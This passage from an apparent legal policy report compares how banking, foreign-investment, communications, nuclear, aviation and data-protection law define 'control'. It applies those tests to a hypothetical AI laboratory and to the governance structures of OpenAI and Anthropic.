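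Delaware has moved towards a stricter definition for lawsuits against controlling shareholders. Under its 2025 statute, as Laster summarises it, a minority shareholder counts as controlling only with at least a third of the votes and power comparable to a majority holder's. I's 30% would fall short. Supporters were worried about excessive litigation, because judges can seldom dismiss a weak case early if control is a question of fact. Laster replies that courts and legislatures have looked at practical power for more than a century. He isn't neutral, since he decided some of the cases he cites for his side, but the federal definitions support him.

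### Banking law: percentages and an official finding

A company that controls a bank becomes a bank holding company, and the Federal Reserve can then examine it, set capital requirements for it and restrict its other businesses. The Bank Holding Company Act dates from 1956. According to the Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020), a company controls another under the Act if it meets any one of three tests:

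- It owns, controls or has power to vote at least 25% of any class of the other company's voting shares.
- It controls in any manner the election of a majority of the directors.
- The Federal Reserve determines, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, that it exercises a "controlling influence" over management or policies.

The definition isn't circular, even though every test contains some form of the word "control". The 25% test can start from ownership, which share records show. The second test is about control of an election, and N's right to appoint five directors settles that. "Controlling influence" might be circular by itself, but the Act has an official body decide whether it exists.

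If L were a bank, both I and N would control it. I would control it because its 30% stake is above the 25% threshold, even though N could outvote I's directors. N would control it through the board, even if it owned no shares.

Congress added the "controlling influence" test in 1970 because investors could stay below the other thresholds and still direct a bank. The Federal Reserve came to read the phrase broadly, so an investor can have a controlling influence without being able to get its way on every decision. A federal appeals court agreed in 1997 that "the mere potential for manipulation of a bank" was enough.

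### Why the Federal Reserve replaced case-by-case decisions

For decades the Federal Reserve decided these cases on their individual facts, because investments and contracts varied too much for rigid rules. According to its 2020 rule, an investor below 25% often found it difficult to tell whether the Federal Reserve would treat it as controlling. The regulator wanted to make the factors and thresholds it had developed over the years more transparent and consistent. Manatt's *Passive-Aggressive* quotes the chair, Jerome Powell, who promised "clearer rules of the road" and expected banks to find it easier to raise capital.

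The rule creates presumptions of control that become stricter as the investor's voting stake grows. The table shows the links that trigger a presumption in each range. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Reserve Final Rule for Determining "Control"* (2020) points out that any one of these links is enough.

| Link with the company | Investor has 5% to under 10% of a class of votes | 10% to under 15% | 15% to under 25% |
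|---|---|---|---|
| Seats on the board | A quarter or more | A quarter or more | A quarter or more |
| Directors who can make or block major decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contract rights that significantly restrict major decisions | Any | Any | Any |
| Senior managers from the investor | Two, or the chief executive | Two, or the chief executive | One |
| Business with the investor, as a share of the company's revenue or expenses | 10% or more | 5% or more | 2% or more |
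| Business on terms that are not market terms | No presumption | Any | Any |
| Seats on a committee that can bind the company | No presumption | More than a quarter | More than a quarter |
| Seeking other shareholders' proxies to elect directors | No presumption | For a quarter or more of the board | For a quarter or more of the board |
| Chair of the board | No presumption | No presumption | The investor's representative |

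Whatever its voting stake, an investor is presumed to control a company if it holds at least a third of the company's total equity, manages the company under a contract, or has to include the company in its own consolidated accounts. An investor with 35% of the total equity therefore couldn't avoid the presumption by exchanging most of its voting shares for non-voting ones, even if that left it with only 4% of the votes.

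Suppose L is subject to these rules and I sells shares until it has 24% of the votes. It can then have two of the nine directors, which is 22% of the board, but not three. It also has to limit its business with L. L's revenue is $300 million, so buying $6 million of L's services in a year would trigger the presumption. At 14% of the votes, that threshold would be $15 million, and at 9% it would be $30 million.

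The test can also apply to a supplier. Suppose L spends $500 million a year, including $200 million on computing from cloud company C. If C bought 6% of L's votes, the Federal Reserve would presume that C controlled L, because C's bills make up 40% of L's expenses. If C bought only 4%, this presumption would not apply, although L would depend on C's machines just as much.

### Critics of the banking rule

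Many banks and investors told the Federal Reserve that the business thresholds were too low. They argued that the rule treated influence over a contract as influence over a whole company, and that it would discourage banks from investing in technology start-ups. At least one proposed thresholds of 50%, 33% and 25% of revenue or expenses instead of 10%, 5% and 2%. The Federal Reserve kept its figures but stopped counting business that was large only for the investor. It accepted that such business might give the investor a reason to seek influence but not the ability to exert it.

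The critics are right that a big supplier doesn't necessarily have power over its customer. C's threat to withdraw would matter little if L could move its work to another cloud company within a week, but it would be serious if nobody else had enough chips. L might spend the same percentage of its expenses on C in both cases. The Federal Reserve partly conceded this problem when it reserved the right to look at relationships that were hard to replace and necessary for a company's core functions.

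Other critics thought the old system had worked well. They feared that investors would gain more influence over banks without facing bank regulation, and wanted the Federal Reserve to keep its discretion because investors' relationships with banks vary so much. The Federal Reserve did keep the power to find control on the facts of a case, but said it generally didn't expect to do so unless a presumption applied. According to a commentary on Mondaq, publishing the thresholds would probably not end the guesswork, and a new body of "unwritten lore" would develop about how to read the rule. The commentary also noted that the rule was stricter in some respects and generally made no exception for existing investments.

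A company can contest a presumption of control. After a preliminary finding, it has 30 days to offer a plan to end the relationship, apply for approval, or dispute the finding and ask for a hearing. If the Federal Reserve finds a controlling influence, it may order the company to end the relationship or seek permission to keep it, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2023). After *Loper Bright*, a court might interpret "controlling influence" for itself, though the Federal Reserve could argue that Congress expressly gave it the power to decide.

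Goodwin (2020), a law firm, describes formal proceedings as rare because investors treat the presumptions as fixed limits and arrange their deals to stay below them. Squire Patton Boggs (2020) also reports that many investors structure their stakes to avoid a finding of control. It expected the rule to remove only some of the uncertainty. If the presumptions are well chosen, the regulator partly wants this behaviour, because an investor that gives up a board seat also gives up some influence, although one that cuts its stake from 25% to 24.9% gives up almost none.

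### Foreign investment: which decisions count

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. For these reviews, eCFR's *Control* defines control as the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters", whether or not the investor uses it. The power may come from board seats, contracts, a majority or "dominant minority" of the votes, or other means.

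The regulation then lists ten kinds of decision that matter when determining control, and six protections for minority shareholders that don't amount to control by themselves. If investor I were foreign, L's lawyers could compare the terms of I's investment with both lists.

| Right that I might obtain in L | How the regulation treats it |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether L enters or ends significant contracts | A decision that counts |
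| Approving L's operating budget | A decision that counts |
| Appointing or dismissing senior managers | A decision that counts |
| Closing or moving L's research facilities | A decision that counts |
| Setting L's policy on non-public technical information | A decision that counts |
| Blocking the sale of all L's assets, or a voluntary bankruptcy | Not control by itself |
| Blocking L's contracts with its majority investors | Not control by itself |
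| Buying new shares to keep the same percentage | Not control by itself |

L's unpublished model weights would probably be non-public technical information, so the power to decide who can see them would count, even though a share register wouldn't show it.

In the regulation's worked examples, control depends more on an investor's rights than on its percentage stake. A foreign fund with 7% of an American company controls it if the fund can terminate the company's significant contracts. An investor with 9% and a veto over dismissing senior executives also has control. But an investor with 13%, one of seven board seats and only the protections listed in the regulation does not. A general partner with 2% of a partnership controls it if the general partner alone makes the important decisions. If two limited partners with 49% each can veto major investments and choose the partnership's representatives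 on other boards, all three partners have control.

If N were foreign, it would control L under this definition, since its appointees could decide most of the listed matters. I's 30% might be a dominant minority if the shareholders elected the whole board. But because N appoints five directors, a further right, such as a veto over the budget, would probably be needed for I to control L.

The list keeps the definition of "control" from being circular, but it doesn't settle every case, because the regulation also covers "any other similarly important matters" and the committee considers unlisted minority protections case by case. Neither list includes a veto over the release of a new model, though the release would clearly be important to L. Laster notes that Congress wanted the committee to avoid a definition so broad that it would discourage foreign investment or so narrow that it could endanger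 national security.

Avoiding control under the list is usually harder than staying below a percentage threshold, because the investor has to give up an actual power. In one of the regulation's examples, an investor with 20% signs an irrevocable agreement to stay passive and therefore does not have control. The committee also has separate rules for some investments that fall short of control, so it doesn't need to broaden the definition to review every worrying stake.

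### Communications law: who runs the licensed business

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses the use of radio frequencies, and a company needs its approval before taking control of a licence or of the company that holds it. A licence holder could evade this rule by keeping the licence in its own name while somebody else ran the station. In its 1963 decision *Intermountain Microwave*, the FCC set out six questions for determining who has control in fact. The table applies them to L as if L held a licence to train frontier models.

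| The FCC's question | Facts that suggest L has control | Facts that suggest I has taken over |
|---|---|---|
| Does the licence holder have unrestricted use of the facilities and equipment? | L uses its rented chips as it wishes | L needs I's permission to start a run |
| Who controls daily operations? | L's managers supervise training | I's engineers supervise it |
| Who makes and carries out policy decisions, including applications to the regulator? | L's board and executives | I's staff set policy and write L's applications |
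| Who hires, supervises and dismisses the staff? | L | I |
| Who pays the debts and operating expenses? | L, from its own accounts | I pays the bills directly |
| Who receives the income and profits? | L | I, under a contract |

One question repeats the word "control", but it concerns control of daily operations, which witnesses and records can establish. Applying the definition therefore depends on the facts, as it does under Rule 405, but with more guidance about which facts matter. The Supreme Court had treated control as a question of fact in *Rochester Telephone v. United States* (1939), a case about an FCC decision. Laster notes that the Court refused to require a minimum of one-third of the votes for control.

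The questions have no fixed weights, and their answers can conflict. According to a court decision published by Justia, the FCC found that a newspaper company, the Journal, had gained control of the radio station WWIZ through "its hold on the corporation's pursestrings". The Journal had supplied the initial operating capital and essentially paid for the station's construction. Cheques needed a second signature, and the Journal's staff held back those for unusual expenses until its representative, Horvitz, approved them. An FCC examiner had found that Schafitz, with whom the Journal had made the arrangement, still ran the business and the broadcasts, which was true for the station's first six months. If I had to approve each of L's payments, the FCC might be unsure who controlled the licence even if L's researchers ran every experiment.

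An inquiry like this can take a long time. La Star applied in September 1983 to build six mobile-telephone cells near New Orleans, and the FCC was still deciding in 1992 who controlled the applicant. The administrative law judge had examined that question by looking at how La Star was formed and how it had pursued its application. Other disputes in the case also contributed to the delay.

Shareholder I would not control the licensed business just because it held 30% of L's votes. Whether N would control it is less certain. N's five directors make policy, but only as members of L's board, and L's own managers handle the staff, machines and money. An outside manager with no shares could have more control over the licensed business than Shareholder I or N.

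### When I, N, both or neither controls L

The table compares some possible arrangements. The foreign-investment column assumes that I and N are both foreign, and the banking column applies the Federal Reserve's presumptions to L.

| Arrangement | Securities | Banking | Foreign investment | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N appoints five of nine directors; I has 30% of the votes and no special rights | Probably N alone | Both | N; probably not I | Not I; perhaps N |
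| The same, but I can also veto the budget and the dismissal of executives | N, perhaps with I | Both | Both | Depends on who uses these powers in practice |
| N has no role; I has 30%, small holders have the rest, and I's candidates win the board | I | I | I | I only if it also runs the business |
| N appoints one director; I has 13% and no special rights | Probably neither | Neither | Probably neither | Neither |
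| N has no role; I has no shares but manages L under a contract | I | I, by presumption | I | I |

Laster argues that people exaggerate the differences between American definitions of control, because control depends on more than formal ownership under all the laws he compares. He is largely right about how the laws test for control, and they give the same result for the contract manager in the last row. But they can give different results for an investor with 30%, as in the first row, mainly because banking law treats 25% as conclusive even if another party could outvote the investor.

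Several arrangements also produce two controllers. This causes little difficulty when a law only adds up revenue, since it can include both I's and N's. But a law that requires "the controller" of L to apply for a licence would have to specify which one must apply, or make each responsible.

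## How do nuclear, aviation and data protection law define control of an activity?

Under company law, laboratory L can have two controllers, the investor I and the foundation N, even if neither has ever handled a model. Nuclear, aviation and data protection law instead define control by who runs a reactor, directs a flight, or decides what happens to personal data. Under similar tests, L itself would usually control its training run, whoever held its shares. Nuclear law also takes into account who owns or controls the company that holds the licence.

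### The nuclear operator

The Vienna Convention determines who pays for a nuclear accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Consolidated Text of the Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (1997) defines a plant's operator as the person "designated or recognized by the Installation State" as its operator. A "person" can be a company, a public body, an international organisation or the state itself. The Installation State is normally the country where the plant stands, so a victim can identify the operator from the plant's location and the state's records, without proving who worked in the control room or owned the shares.

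If the plant isn't in any country's territory, the Installation State is the treaty party that operates it or authorises its operation. The treaty doesn't define "operate", so a plant on a platform in the high seas could lead to a dispute.

The definition is harder to apply before a state has named an operator. Suppose a company builds a reactor in secret and it leaks. Under the Convention, only the operator is liable for nuclear damage, so the company could argue that the victims have no claim against anyone because no operator was designated. A court might answer that the state had "recognized" the company by granting it permits or inspecting the site, since that word seems to require less than a formal appointment, but a truly secret plant would have had no permits or inspections.

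The Convention also gives no criteria for choosing an operator, so a state could designate a subsidiary with no assets. The Convention reduces this risk by requiring the operator to carry insurance or other financial security. If that falls short, the state must pay the difference up to the liability limit, which gives it a reason to choose a company that can pay.

An AI law that relied on designation alone would not cover a laboratory that trained a model before the agency knew about the laboratory. The law could close this gap by requiring anyone who plans a training run above 10^26 operations to apply for designation, so that the laboratory would have a duty before the agency named it.

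### Liability that falls on one party

The operator's liability is absolute, so victims don't have to prove that the operator was careless. It is also exclusive, which lawyers call channelling. If a faulty valve causes an accident, the victims claim from the operator, not the valve's manufacturer. The operator can recover the money only under a written contract that expressly allows it, or from an individual who intended to cause damage. The main exceptions to the operator's liability are for war and, if national law allows, for victims whose own gross negligence or deliberate act contributed to the harm.

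In return, a state may cap what the operator owes. The cap must normally be at least 300 million special drawing rights, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account. A state may lower it to 150 million if public funds cover the next 150 million. If an accident then causes 500 million in damage, the operator pays 150 million, public funds pay 150 million, and the remaining 200 million may go uncompensated.

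Under the Convention, an operator that sends fuel to another plant remains liable until the receiving operator accepts liability in a written contract or, if the contract does not specify when liability passes, takes charge of the fuel. A haulier can become the operator for a shipment only if it asks to, the original operator agrees and the state designates it. On the Convention's wording, the sender remains liable for fuel stolen on the way, because a thief is not the operator of another plant. Under California's SB 53, L must likewise still report if stolen weights cause death or injury.

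Cristian Trout proposed a similar system for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Developers of frontier models would have strict, exclusive but limited liability for catastrophic events, and would have to insure against it. Compulsory insurance would help cover damages that exceed a developer's assets, and Trout expects insurers to monitor developers and advise them on preventing losses.

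Exclusive liability creates a difficulty when F changes the model. Suppose F strips the safeguards from its own copy and a customer uses that copy to cause a disaster. L pays and F may owe nothing, so F has less reason to be careful. A reactor operator can test a valve before installing it, but L can't inspect work that F later does on its own machines. A legislature could adapt the rule for hauliers by designating F as the operator of its copy. The legislature should probably not require L's agreement, since L might refuse or agree for reasons unrelated to safety.

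### Who may hold the licence

Nuclear law treats liability for accidents separately from responsibility for preventing them. The Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994) requires each state to ensure that "prime responsibility" for a plant's safety rests with the licence holder. Hiring a contractor doesn't transfer that responsibility. The treaty defines a licence as an authorisation from the regulatory body, and the regulatory body as the body with legal authority to grant licences. Each definition refers to the other, so the state settles who the regulator is by giving a particular agency that authority.

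In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act bars the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) from licensing a reactor to a company that it knows or has reason to believe is "owned, controlled, or dominated" by foreign interests. The NRC's *Final Standard Review Plan on Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (1999) treats a company as meeting this description if a foreign interest has the power, direct or indirect, to decide matters affecting the company's management or operations, whether or not that power is used.

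Early drafts of the Act barred foreign stakes above 5%, but Congress dropped the figure. When AmerGen, an energy company, asked for a percentage below which the NRC would presume no foreign control, the agency refused. It cited the "perhaps limitless creativity" of people who design corporate structures, and feared that any safe harbour would overlook some important fact. A rough limit still developed in practice. NRC staff (2016) reported that they had not approved any application with more than 50% foreign ownership, except in one unusual case where US citizens owned most of the stock. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, later published detailed thresholds for banks.

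Under the 1999 plan, funding alone doesn't amount to control. A foreign company could pay half or more of a reactor's construction costs, be consulted on policy and choose some of the staff, provided that the American applicant kept the power of approval and direction. But according to the NRC, even a co-owner that plays no part in operating the plant must apply for a licence and pass the foreign-control review.

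An applicant with a foreign-control problem can submit a "negation action plan". Under the plan, the applicant might end a loan, reduce its income from foreign sources or give particular directors oversight duties. An AI regulator could use the same approach. For example, if I had a veto over L's budget, the regulator could license L on condition that I gave up the veto.

The old rule stopped at least one large project. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates approach to foreign ownership* reports that in 2012 a licensing board ruled that UniStar could not build and operate a new plant at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, because the French company EDF owned UniStar. UniStar's American partner had pulled out, according to K&L Gates' *New Nuclear Regulations Expand Opportunities for Foreign Ownership and Investment* (2026), and the plans were eventually cancelled.

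Congress relaxed the prohibition on foreign control in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. The NRC's *Exceptions From Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (2026) implements the change for reactors, and the NRC confirmed that it would take effect on 7 July 2026. A company controlled by a government, company or citizen of India or any of 36 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) can now receive a reactor licence. The NRC excluded Turkey, another OECD member, because of American sanctions on a Turkish defence agency. The NRC must still find that the licence would not harm national security or public health and safety. The prohibition remains for production facilities, which include plants that reprocess spent fuel.

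The new exception depends partly on where a company is incorporated. If a Dutch company owns the applicant and a Chinese group owns the Dutch company, the applicant seems to fit the exception because its direct owner is incorporated in a listed country. Under the export rules for chips, the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters would also matter. The NRC could still refuse the application on security grounds, or find that the Chinese group controlled the applicant and fell outside the exception. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, notes that the rule doesn't settle how the agency will assess ownership structures that include investors from other countries.

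### Consent to a change of control

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transfer of licenses* bars anyone from transferring a reactor licence without the NRC's written consent, including indirectly "through transfer of control of the license". Otherwise, a company could pass the NRC's checks and then have its shares sold to an owner the NRC had not checked. The new party must be qualified to hold the licence, and the transfer must comply with the law.

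Anyone who wants to buy most of the voting shares in a company that holds a reactor licence needs consent in advance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), even if the company keeps its name, staff and plant. The NRC says that licence transfers generally involve changes of ownership at the corporate level and no technical changes to the plant. It has reviewed more than 115 applications since 1999, according to its *Reactor License Transfers*.

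Under SB 53, the same purchase could make L a large frontier developer, but no official would have to approve I. A consent rule would also require a definition of control, but it would let L and the regulator settle a doubtful case before the deal, when I could still change its terms.

### Operational control of a flight

In American aviation law, operational control means exercising authority over "initiating, conducting or terminating a flight". The definition isn't circular, because it explains control in ordinary words. It matters who has operational control because a company that carries passengers for payment needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and must meet stricter standards of pilot training and maintenance than a private operator. An aircraft owner can try to avoid those standards by making the passengers appear to be running their own flight.

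The FAA's *Truth in Leasing* (2016) explains who has operational control of a leased aircraft. In a "dry lease", the customer rents an aircraft without a crew and normally has operational control. In a "wet lease", the owner supplies the aircraft and at least one crew member, and normally keeps control. In a sham dry lease, the contract describes an aircraft without a crew, but the owner's people service and fly it. Customers who sign such a contract may become legally responsible for a flight they thought they had only booked.

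To find out who has control, the FAA suggests asking:

- who assigns the crew and decides to begin or end a flight
- whom the pilots work for
- who maintains the aircraft, and where
- who checks before departure that the flight complies with the rules
- who schedules the maintenance and pays for it
- who decides how much fuel the flight needs, and who buys it
- who pays airport fees and similar costs

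The aircraft's owner can have operational control even if the lease expressly gives the customer tasks such as dispatching and fuelling. The FAA's *Evaluate an Aircraft Lease Agreement for Regulatory Compliance Under § 91.23* (2020) tells inspectors to consider the "totality of the circumstances", including how the flights actually take place. If a company leases its aircraft and crew to a closely connected individual, the agency may hold either or both responsible. Using separate suppliers for the aircraft and crew doesn't necessarily give the customer operational control. In a 2017 letter quoted by Aviation Business Journal (2018), the agency's lawyers ask whether the parties "acted in concert" to provide the two as a package.

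For large aircraft, the contract still helps the FAA identify the party with operational control. It must name that party, which must certify that it understands its duties. The parties must mail a copy to the FAA within 24 hours of signing and notify the agency at least 48 hours before the first flight. The agency can reject the contract's designation if the facts show that another party has control. An AI law could require L and F to file a similar statement about F's version of the model.

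A certificate holder can also let another company operate flights under its name. After a business jet crashed at Teterboro, New Jersey, in 2005, investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the certificate holder had lost operational control. The NTSB's *Operational Control* describes another company, Platinum, as the "de facto carrier". It also criticises the FAA's guidance from before the accident, under which operational control often meant little more than a procedure for locating flights. Later that year, the FAA's *Wet Lease Policy Guidance* (2005) proposed guidance on arrangements in which certified carriers give up control to uncertified companies.

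Because control depends on all the facts, honest parties can't always predict the result. According to AIN's *How Dry Leases Can Prevent Illegal Charter* (2021), the FAA has no specific criteria for when a dry lease turns into an illegal wet lease. One note in the leasing circular says that customers responsible for any item on the list have some operational control, but the next says that customers who are not responsible for "any or all" of the items have none. A customer who only buys the fuel could fit both descriptions.

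Operational control can change from one flight to the next. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clarification of operational control*, a part-owner of an aircraft in a fractional ownership programme can have operational control when it carries passengers the owner has chosen, but not when the crew moves it empty to another airport. The party in operational control can also be someone other than the pilot. On scheduled international flights, for example, the airline is responsible for operational control while the captain commands the aircraft and crew, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014).

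The distinction between wet and dry leases fits rented computing well. In the table, cloud company C owns the chips.

| Arrangement | Who directs the work | Who can stop it | Probable holder of operational control |
|---|---|---|---|
| L rents chips and trains with its own staff | L | L, or C by cutting off the machines | L, as in a dry lease |
| C supplies chips and engineers, who run the training for L | C, to L's specification | C or L | C, as in a wet lease |
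| F orders fine-tuning from L, which keeps the weights | L, to F's specification | L or F | L, as in a wet lease |
| F fine-tunes its own copy on C's chips | F | F, or C by cutting off the machines | F, as in a dry lease |

The word "terminating" could wrongly give C control in the first and last rows, because C can end the work by cutting off the machines. An airport can stop a flight by closing its runway, but that doesn't make it the operator. A drafter who borrows the definition should exclude suppliers whose only power is to withdraw their equipment.

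### The controller in data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most of its duties on the "controller", the person or body that, "alone or jointly with others", determines the purposes and means of processing personal data. A "processor" handles data on a controller's behalf and has fewer duties. If a processor starts to determine the purposes and means, the GDPR treats it as a controller for that work, even if it is a processor under its contract. Where national or EU law sets the purposes and means, that law can also name the controller, much as a state names a nuclear operator.

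The least clear word in the definition is "means". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, distinguishes essential means from technical ones. Essential means include which data to use, whose data they are, how long to keep them and who may see them. A processor can choose technical means, such as the software, without becoming a controller. By this test, if L's training data included personal data, L would be a controller because it chose the data and the aim. C would not be a controller just because it chose the servers.

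In three judgments, the EU's Court of Justice extended the concept of a controller to organisations that never saw the data or received only part of what was derived from it. All three judgments applied the GDPR's predecessor, which defined a controller in essentially the same way.

*Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018) concerned a German education company with a fan page on Facebook. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about its audience. A regulator ordered the company to close the page because nobody had told visitors about the cookies. The company replied that Facebook did the processing. The Court held that the two were joint controllers because the company had enabled Facebook to place the cookies by creating the page, and had influenced the processing by choosing criteria for the statistics. The company could be a controller without having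 access to the personal data. The Court added that joint control doesn't mean equal responsibility, because the parties may be involved at different stages and to different degrees.

In *Jehovah's Witnesses* (2018), members of the religious community in Finland took notes about people they visited, including their beliefs and family circumstances. The community said the members did this on their own account. The Court held that the community was a joint controller with them because it organised, coordinated and encouraged the preaching for which they collected the data. The community did not need to see the notes or give written instructions about them to be a controller.

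*Fashion ID* (2019) limited joint control to the stages of processing whose purposes and means a party helps determine. An online clothes shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook even if they didn't click on it or have a Facebook account. The Court held that the shop was a joint controller for collecting the data and sending them to Facebook, since it had chosen to include the button and hoped for better publicity. It was not a controller for what Facebook did with the data afterwards, because it could not determine the purposes or means of that stage. The shop's duties to inform visitors and obtain any consent needed therefore covered only the collection and transmission.

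### Has joint control become too wide?

Michal Bobek, the Advocate General who advised the Court in *Fashion ID*, warned that if everyone is responsible, nobody will be responsible in practice. He asked why an internet provider or even an electricity company wouldn't be a controller if making the processing possible were enough for joint control. Small organisations also have little power to change how a platform works. The education company couldn't change Facebook's cookies, although it could close its page.

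The Court argues that a broad definition protects people effectively, since an organisation could otherwise escape its duties by using someone else's platform. Dividing control by stage also answers much of Bobek's objection, and he had recommended limiting the shop's responsibility to the operations it helped to determine. The Court followed the same approach in *IAB Europe* (2024), a case about an advertising association that had written a standard for recording users' consent. It held that the association could be a joint controller for recording those preferences, but was not automatically one for the advertising that followed.

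The reply is less convincing when somebody sues for damages. Under the GDPR, each controller that took part in the same processing and bears any responsibility for the harm is liable to the victim for all of it, and can then recover the others' shares. The shop may have to pay the full amount first, even if it was only slightly to blame for a stage. Victims don't have to work out how to divide the blame, but a small firm might take a long time to recover money from a large platform.

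For AI, the same definition would cover more parties than a test of who operates the system. Suppose N plans a series of training runs with L to advance N's charitable aims, and encourages L's researchers to carry them out. By analogy with *Jehovah's Witnesses*, N could be a joint controller of the runs even if it never saw the weights. Appointing L's directors would probably not be enough by itself to make N a controller, and holding shares would probably not be enough to make I one. The American rule in *Bestfoods* is harder to meet because N would have to direct the relevant operations.

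Jennifer Cobbe and Jatinder Singh argue in *Artificial Intelligence as a Service* (2021) that, under the GDPR, providers of cloud-based AI are often joint controllers with their customers for parts of the processing. On this view, L and F might share control when F sends its customers' data to a model that L hosts. In a 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board treated development and deployment as stages that may have different controllers. It expects a company that deploys someone else's model to make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer processed personal data unlawfully. F would therefore be responsible for its own stage, but would also have to consider how L had trained the model.

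### Training, holding and running a model

Training is the easiest of these activities to fit into the older regimes. A large run lasts weeks or months and uses machines in known places. A regulator could designate the responsible party before the run begins, as a state does for a reactor, and use the FAA's questions to check that this party actually controls the run.

The nuclear rule for choosing the state works less well if the machines are in several countries. Suppose L trains one model across data centres in Norway and Canada. Each country would be the Installation State for its own site, and they might designate different companies. The Vienna Convention lets a state treat several installations of one operator as a single installation, but only if they are on the same site. An AI treaty would need a rule for the whole run, such as having L's home country designate the operator. Alternatively,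 it could make the two operators jointly liable, as the Convention does when it isn't reasonably possible to separate the damage each caused.

Holding the weights is harder to compare with holding nuclear fuel. When one plant sends fuel to another, the sender no longer has it, so responsibility can pass with the fuel. If L sends the weights to F, both have a complete copy. F can take responsibility for its copy, but that is no reason to release L from responsibility for the copy it keeps. If L publishes the weights, anyone can download them, so no regulator could designate every holder or approve every transfer. Lawmakers would have to decide before publication what L should remain responsible for afterwards.

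The aviation test and the GDPR's division by stage are more useful once several companies run a model, because neither assumes a single operator or site. F can be responsible for its version while L remains responsible for training the original. The word "initiating" in the aviation test is a poor guide for models, since users start millions of conversations. It would be better to ask who keeps the service available and sets the conditions for its use. Dividing responsibility by stage also doesn't settle who caused a particular accident. If L's training left a dangerous ability in the model and F removed the safeguard that contained it, both stages contributed, and the law would still need a rule about who pays the victims.

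An agency could apply the NRC's consent rule to I's purchase of a controlling stake in L even though no reactor is involved, because L has shareholders, directors and contracts whether its machines are in one building or ten. But the rule would not apply if L sold I a copy of the weights, because control of L would not change. To cover both deals, a licensing law would need one consent rule for control of the company and another for transfers of the model.

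## Whom would these tests name at today's frontier AI companies?

Laboratory L has one large investor and one foundation behind it. Real frontier developers have more complicated ownership, and some have deliberately separated share ownership from voting power. Four tests based on the older regimes show how much this matters. Under a majority test, the responsible party is whoever owns more than half the shares. Under a board test, it is whoever can choose most of the directors. A 25% presumption, which takes its figure from banking law, covers anyone who holds a quarter of any class of voting shares. Under a conduct test, the responsible party is whoever directs the training, regardless of shareholding, much as responsibility in aviation law depends on who directs a flight.

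### OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a business subsidiary in 2019. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the arrangement since a reorganisation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the business, OpenAI Group PBC, and can replace them at any time. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, must pursue a stated mission and consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. When the reorganisation closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the Group, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. No shareholder met the majority test, but the Foundation met the board test through its power to appoint directors.

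Those percentages may have fallen since. According to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, the company was worth $730 billion without it. If neither Microsoft nor the Foundation bought any of the new shares, their stakes would be:

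Microsoft: 27% x 730/852 = about 23%

Foundation: 26% x 730/852 = about 22%

Both would be below 25%. But a blog post on bubbles.town about Microsoft's accounts to 31 March still puts the company's stake in OpenAI at about 27%, so the dilution may have come later or been smaller. The 25% presumption could stop applying to Microsoft because other investors bought shares, even if Microsoft's rights stayed the same. Fortune (2025) reports that those rights include access to OpenAI's technology through 2032.

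OpenAI Group conducts the training, but Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the Foundation can veto new model releases under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. A committee of the Foundation also oversees safety and security across OpenAI. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board, and under *Bestfoods* a court would presume that they act for the Group when they run its affairs. That presumption would not cover a decision by the Foundation's own committee to block or approve a release. The Foundation might then be responsible for the release decision, though not for the training.

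### Anthropic

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It has five classes of common stock, only one of which the public can buy (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). The table is based on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), except for the number of board seats, which comes from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

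| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of the votes on general matters | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of three directors | No |
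| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Nobody owns most of Anthropic's shares. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* puts Amazon's stake at 14.7% and Google's at 13.7%. The co-founders together own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options, according to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A valuation of $1.1 trillion at the offer price of $83 implies about 13.3 billion shares, so the founders own roughly 13% of the company.

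The founders still have a majority of the general votes through their single Class F share. But those votes elect only three directors, while the trust, which Anthropic describes as a body of financially disinterested trustees, elects four. A law that defined control as more than half the votes would probably identify Founder LLC as the controller, while one based on board appointments would identify the trust. The 25% presumption covers both, since each holds an entire voting class.

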